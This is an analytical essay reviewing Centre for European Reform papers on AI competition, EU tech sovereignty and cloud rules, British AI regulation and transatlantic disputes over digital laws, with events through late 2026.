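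Meyers and Springford expected governments' supercomputers to help, and thought that smaller models might need less computing power. Stanford researchers had built a language model for $600. Much of the training data was freely available online, and specialist data often belonged to companies outside the technology industry, such as legal publishers. Large firms also struggled to keep their best researchers. All but one of the Google employees who wrote a famous AI paper had left the company, some for start-ups such as Inflection AI and Adept AI. But Meyers and Springford thought the shortage of advanced chips, designed by Nvidia and made in Taiwan, could be the biggest barrier.

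They were right that newcomers could succeed. No single company has won the whole market. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the first two began as start-ups. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

But the newcomers needed huge sums, and much of the money came from the large technology firms. Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. The $600 model was never good evidence that computing power would matter less, because the researchers had adapted a model that Meta had already paid to train. Events in 2024 also undermined the argument about staff. Microsoft hired the founders of Inflection and most of its employees, and Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and part of its team.

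European companies have not joined the leaders, although the 2023 paper listed models from Sweden, France and Germany. The best open models, which anyone can download, now come from China. They are some months behind the leading American models, but they give European businesses an alternative, as Meyers and Springford hoped open models would.

The 2023 paper also warned that technology giants might use their existing products to favour their own AI. A company with a good model may then still struggle to reach customers. Such favouritism has become a central concern for the Commission. In April 2026 it threatened to order Meta to let competing AI assistants back onto WhatsApp. In July it issued binding measures, described in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), to give other companies' AI services the same access to Android features as Google's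 own. It also told Google to share search data with competing search engines.

### The American order on Anthropic's models

When Meyers and Springford wrote in 2023, American developers were building 73 per cent of large AI models and Chinese developers 15 per cent. They thought this lead was "not relevant" to European productivity, but that relying on foreign suppliers might be a problem if too many were in one country, especially a geopolitical rival.

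Meyers (2026) expressed more concern in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, which the CER published in July 2026. Meyers began with an American order against Anthropic and said that foreign governments could cut off technology on which Europe depended. The 2023 paper was about productivity and the 2026 paper mainly about security, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But the 2023 paper did not discuss whether an ally might restrict access.

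On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models remained available. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards and feared that people might use the model for cyberattacks. The company replied that the weakness was minor and that other public models could do the same things.

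The EU's cybersecurity agency lost access to Mythos, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to an earlier version, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Later in June, the US government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again.

The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, but Meyers's paper, dated a week later, still described them as in force. The German broadcaster DW also reported that the controls had been lifted, and said officials had asked OpenAI to limit a new model to approved partners. Anthropic has promised to let federal authorities test its most powerful models before release, so Washington may be able to raise objections earlier next time.

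The episode supports Meyers's point that Europeans can lose an important service overnight. It is a weaker argument for the law he went on to discuss, which is mainly about cloud computing, because storing data in Europe would not have given anyone access to Fable.

### Richer or safer?

The Commission proposed its Tech Sovereignty Package in June 2026. The package promises support for European chip and AI companies, but with little new money. Its main part is the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). Cloud computing means renting storage, software and processing power over the internet. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold about 70 per cent of the European market, while European firms' share has fallen from nearly 30 per cent in 2017 to about half that.

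CADA deals with two dangers. One is a "kill switch", such as an American president ordering companies to stop serving European governments. The other is foreign authorities obtaining Europeans' data.

Each member-state would assess how badly either could harm a public service, and give that service an "assurance level". At the basic level, a cloud provider would have to store and process data in the EU. Higher levels, for areas such as defence, would require increasing independence from other countries. Providers from "trusted" countries, probably including the United States, could qualify for at least some levels. The Commission estimates that CADA would exclude non-EU providers from between 1 and 10 per cent of government cloud contracts, depending on how governments applied it.

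Meyers thought this would do little to help European cloud companies. The Commission recently bought "sovereign" cloud services worth €180 million, while member-states have agreements worth at least €10.8 billion with the large American companies. Governments might also favour their own national providers, so that no European company became large enough to compete.

The strictest contracts could be expensive to win. Providers would have to show that no foreign company or country controlled the design and development of any of their software, which few could do today. American companies already offer "sovereign" services with European data storage and strong encryption. Except for the few contracts reserved for European providers, they might find the new rules easier to meet than their smaller European competitors would.

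Meyers was not sure that CADA would make Europe much safer. It would protect a small share of government contracts, while most businesses would still depend on American services. But extending the rules to private companies could make Europe poorer, because companies would become less competitive if they had to buy European alternatives that were worse or cost more. Policy-makers would be betting that the extra demand would eventually make European technology firms good enough to justify this cost. He thought the Commission was wise to start with public contracts and one product.

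The CER's 2023 advice that European businesses adopt AI quickly raises the same conflict. If the best models are American, following that advice will make businesses more productive but also more dependent on American technology.

EuroStack, a group of European technology executives, wants a more ambitious industrial policy, both for security and so that more of the money from digital technology goes to European companies, investors and workers. EuroStack's supporters could reply to Meyers that if CADA directs too little demand to European firms to help them grow, governments should direct more. This is a fair response to his point about scale, but it does not answer his concern about the customers who would have to pay for it.

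The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters include large technology companies, wants fewer restrictions. It has argued that cloud rules should depend on how secure a service is, not on its owner's nationality. This approach works better against one of the two dangers CADA addresses than the other, because strong encryption can stop a foreign government from reading data but cannot stop a company from obeying an order to switch off its service.

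Meyers argued that Europe should develop technologies that other countries cannot do without, so that an American government would have to consider how Europe might respond before cutting off a service. He recommended deeper capital markets, more flexible labour rules for innovative firms and easier expansion across the EU, and warned against supporting every existing European technology company indefinitely.

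This could make Europe richer and safer, but it would take many years. It would deter Washington only if European governments were willing to withhold something valuable. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Threatening to stop its exports would give Europe leverage, but carrying out the threat would hurt ASML and the chip supply that Europe's own companies rely on.

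## What does the CER advise Britain to do about EU technology rules?

The CER advises Britain to pass a narrow AI law that fits with the EU's, and to try to influence how the EU applies that law. Meyers set out this advice in July 2024, three weeks after Labour won a general election on a manifesto that promised to regulate AI. In December 2026 Britain still had no AI law, and ministers feared that the country might lose access to the best American models if it passed one.

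### A law for a handful of companies

Labour had promised rules only for the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *In the UK's plans for AI, Brussels still looms large* (Meyers, 2024) agreed that Britain should regulate these companies, because several developers had failed to keep voluntary commitments made to the previous government. Meyers also thought the duties Labour had in mind, such as safety testing and better cybersecurity, were sensible and similar to the EU's.

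But he wanted the British law to cover fewer models than the AI Act. He found the EU's test for systemic risk complicated and uncertain, and thought it might apply to many models already in use. He recommended a higher and clearer threshold.

Meyers advised against new rules for businesses that use AI or build it into their products. Countries did not agree on which uses were the riskiest, and Britain already had laws on cybersecurity, employment and equality. If it relied on those laws, companies might choose to try out new uses of AI in Britain rather than in the EU. But existing law mostly helps people who know something has gone wrong. A rejected job applicant may never find out that an AI system made the decision, let alone that it discriminated.

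Labour also wanted developers to test their own models and share the results with the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that had been testing models itself. Meyers preferred this arrangement, which resembles the AI Act's. He argued that nobody yet knew how to test AI reliably, and that developers were more likely than a regulator to understand their models' faults. The government would also need fewer AI specialists, who were scarce, and companies would not have to hand over as much information. But a company that is eager to release a model has a reason to test it less rigorously, and a supervisor with few specialists may not notice that the tests were weak.

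Meyers suggested that any company following the EU's harmonised standards should automatically count as complying with British law. This would save companies from proving the same thing twice. For general-purpose AI models, which still have no such standards, Britain would have had to accept the EU's code of practice instead.

### Would developers follow EU rules in Britain anyway?

Meyers thought the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models might spread beyond the EU through the Brussels effect. Developers want their models used as widely as possible, partly because user feedback improves many of them, so they would rather not make a separate version for Europe. He acknowledged that this raised the question of whether Britain needed its own rules at all. The Brussels effect also made British rules less risky, because if the EU's rules slowed innovation, Britain would be affected whether or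 not it copied them. He expected rules on particular uses of AI to spread less, since companies can use AI differently in each country.

The evidence for this is mixed. Most leading Western developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which shows only that they accept the rules in Europe. Companies often treat Europe separately. Apple delayed some AI features there, and Meyers (2025) noted in *Why tech firms should not stoke transatlantic tensions* that when Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, it said it had "no immediate plans" to do the same in the EU. Both examples fit his distinction, because they concern features and policies that are easy to vary by country, not the underlying models.

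The law firm Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* says that the EU's 450 million consumers give large technology companies a strong reason to follow its standards worldwide. But this claim is about digital rules in general, and it does not identify a developer that changed a model everywhere because of the AI Act. Meyers himself linked to a Brookings Institution article whose title predicts that the Act will have "a limited Brussels effect".

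Even a strong Brussels effect would give Britain only part of what a British law could provide. British users benefit if a developer makes a model safer to satisfy the Commission. But the AI Act gives the British government no right to see a model before release, be told about accidents or stop a dangerous product. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, includes all three in its list of ten gaps in British law. Meyers's reasoning is a good argument against writing separate British safety standards, but not against giving British authorities their own powers.

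### Influence without a vote

Since many British companies must follow the AI Act to sell in the EU, Meyers wanted Britain to help shape how it worked in practice. Britain lost its vote on EU laws when it left, but Europe's standards bodies are open to foreign companies and usually decide by consensus. The previous government had created the AI Standards Hub to help British organisations take part in international standard-setting, and Meyers proposed using it to get British firms involved in the EU's work.

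Meyers also wanted British firms and AISI to help draft the code of practice, because he expected it to influence the later standards. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped to found AISI as a government adviser, was a vice-chair of one of the drafting groups. He took part as an independent expert, however, so his role is weak evidence that the government followed Meyers's advice.

### What happened to the AI bill?

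Labour's plan was more demanding than Meyers had recommended. By his account, it would have made companies hand over their large models to AISI for testing, and the developers, most of them American, were furious. The government dropped the plan. In July 2025 Meyers thought this was only a delay, because ministers had recently promised "comprehensive" AI legislation.

That legislation has not appeared, and the government has no timetable for it, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs on 30 November 2026 that countries should first agree on common principles. He hopes that the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, will adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the compact should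 ensure that people can step in when AI goes wrong, that developers report incidents quickly and that independent experts can check their work.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further on 6 December, saying that independent testing before release should not be a legal duty because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials also worry that creating a regulator could end AISI's early access to American models. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

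Reynolds's fear conflicts with Meyers's view that British rules in line with the EU's would do little extra harm. The leading American developers sell their models in the EU despite the AI Act. But the EU is their largest foreign market, and companies have been more willing to restrict services in smaller countries. Meta blocked news on its platforms in Canada and Australia after both made it share advertising revenue with publishers, though it later lifted the Australian block. Companies also give AISI early access voluntarily, and could stop without losing any British customers.

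The government may still gain some powers over developers through a different law. In October it said it would look at using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Later that month, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that a new government clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Burnham has accepted that the bill does not fully deal with AI.

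Britain has relied on existing law to regulate businesses that use AI, as Meyers advised, though perhaps only by default. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law with duties proportionate to risk. In its reply, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators.

### From safety to security

The government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Meyers thought the new name brought Britain closer to the Trump administration, which worried about national security threats but disliked consumer protection rules for AI. He also called the change rather superficial.

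Meyers wanted duties on developers to replace AISI's direct testing of models, but Britain has kept the testing and has not imposed the duties. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. Meyers seems to have underestimated how much a public body could do. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls AISI an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to new models, or that any action will follow when its safety assessment differs from a company's.

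### Competition rules and the EU partnership

Britain also has its own version of the DMA. It lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decide which firms to regulate and what each must do, instead of setting fixed rules. This gives the regulator more of the flexibility that Meyers had wanted in the DMA, but it also makes the CMA's independence more important. In January 2025, just as the CMA was about to start using its new powers, the government replaced the agency's chair to make it more favourable to growth. Meyers told the EU not to follow this example.

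By July 2025 he thought the CMA was moving slowly and proposing mild remedies, while American and EU authorities were seeking to break up Google. He did not think Trump was the main reason, because Britain had been considering a more targeted approach since at least 2019 and the CMA had faced criticism for trying to block Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision in 2023. In October 2025 the CMA brought Google's search business and both Apple's and Google's mobile platforms under the new regime.

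Relations with the EU have improved, but Britain has no agreement with it on AI rules. At a summit on 20 November 2026, the two sides planned a "digital partnership" for 2027 that could cover AI safety, according to *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026). Leaders have not settled the details, and their joint statement includes the phrase "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", which does not suggest that either side plans to recognise the other's rules. The summit's main results were in other areas. *FAQ* (Edwicker, 2026), a guide from the pro-European campaign group Best for Britain, lists a youth scheme, linked emissions trading and an agreement on food and plant health.

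### American pressure on Europe's digital laws

Meyers wrote two papers in 2025 about Trump's hostility to European technology rules. The first, in January, was a warning to American technology companies. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had just called for working with Trump to push back against European laws he described as censorship. Meyers thought Trump could put real pressure on Europe, through tariffs or by casting doubt on America's commitment to NATO. The EU would not repeal its laws, he thought, but the Commission could quietly enforce them less strictly, and it had already paused some cases for a "review".

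He argued that the companies would regret such a victory. Governments would conclude that relying on a few American firms was unwise, especially for cloud computing and AI, and would start closing sensitive markets such as defence to them. The paper criticised Meta by name and also mentioned the heads of Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, who had courted Trump. All five companies have funded the CER, so it was publicly telling its donors that they were making a mistake, though it appealed to their interests.

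Meyers was right about the direction of policy. The Commission's 2026 cloud proposal, CADA, would restrict some government contracts. *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, finds that Europe's debate about technological sovereignty is now largely about the United States. But lobbying by technology companies was only one possible cause. *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, also points to the interruption of American intelligence and weapons for Ukraine. The commercial damage would be small at first, since CADA would leave most government cloud contracts open to foreign providers.

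The second paper, published in July 2025, dealt with trade. Trump was threatening the EU with 30 per cent tariffs. Britain had already made a deal, after dropping its AI bill and declining to sign a declaration from the Paris AI summit that 66 other countries had endorsed. Meyers advised the EU not to make substantial concessions of this kind.

He thought that Britain had given up less than it seemed. It had kept its tax on digital services and an online safety law that was in many ways stricter than the EU's. It had not clearly gained much either, since most British exports still faced a 10 per cent tariff and the deal was mainly about goods. He doubted that any bargain with Trump would last. The EU could offer symbolic gestures, such as a "dialogue" about the DMA or its decision to drop plans for an EU-wide digital tax. He thought it should reform its digital laws where that would help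 its own economy, and that a little deregulation might be good for it.

American critics wanted the EU to change the laws themselves. *Ending EU Digital Discrimination Must Be Central to Any Trade Deal*, by NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, accuses the EU of systematically targeting American firms. The DMA mostly affects American companies, but the EU has also investigated the Chinese-owned TikTok under the DSA. Tews (2025) argued in *Rebuilding the Transatlantic Tech Alliance* that compliance costs and large fines discourage investment and hurt European consumers. Meyers shared some of her concern about costs, but he thought that weakening the DMA to please Trump would make European policy less predictable and deny start-ups a fair chance to compete.

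Others thought Europe was already too timid. The European Council on Foreign Relations paper *Big tech, Donald Trump, and "techno-imperialism"* argues that the muted response to Zuckerberg and Elon Musk shows "an alarming willingness to capitulate".

The EU kept the DMA and DSA out of the trade framework it announced in August 2025. Within days, however, Trump threatened new tariffs over its digital laws, as the Jacques Delors Centre's *Why the DSA is not up for negotiation* (2025) describes. The American commerce secretary later hinted that lower tariffs on steel and aluminium would depend on looser digital rules. Meyers was right that the EU could make a deal without giving up its laws, and that the deal would not settle the matter. But he was wrong to suggest that technology was not an especially high priority for Trump.

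The EU accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most goods, higher than Britain's. A supporter of concessions could see Britain's lower rate as a reward for making them. Meyers had expected the gap and attributed it to trade balances, since the EU sells more goods to the United States than it buys, while Britain does not. With only two deals to compare, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

### Does anyone follow the CER's advice?

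Journalists use Meyers as an expert. The Wall Street Journal quoted him when the EU agreed the DMA, in *European lawmakers reach deal on sweeping new digital-competition law* (2022). When the law's main duties took effect, he told Fortune that many Western countries would probably copy it if it worked. The CER has also won several prizes from the magazine *Prospect*, including think tank of the year in 2013 and 2018, according to its own profile on a website that collects British think tanks' work.

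The CER can also get people close to law-making to discuss its ideas. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, joined Meyers on the podcast episode *What does AI mean for Europe?* to discuss the AI Act before it became law. Another episode, *Trump's tariffs and digital policy* (2025), promoted the July paper's argument a few days after the paper came out.

None of this shows that the CER changed a policy. Better evidence would be an official crediting one of its papers, or a parliamentary report relying on one to justify a recommendation. Press quotes and podcasts are not enough. The CER may have most effect through its private briefings, but there is little public record of them.

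That later policy matched the CER's advice is weak evidence of its influence too. Labour had already decided to regulate only a handful of AI companies when Meyers recommended it, and he wrote in July 2025 that Europeans already agreed on keeping their digital laws out of trade talks. His more distinctive proposals for Britain, a higher threshold than the EU's and automatic acceptance of EU standards, would be a better test, and Britain has adopted neither.
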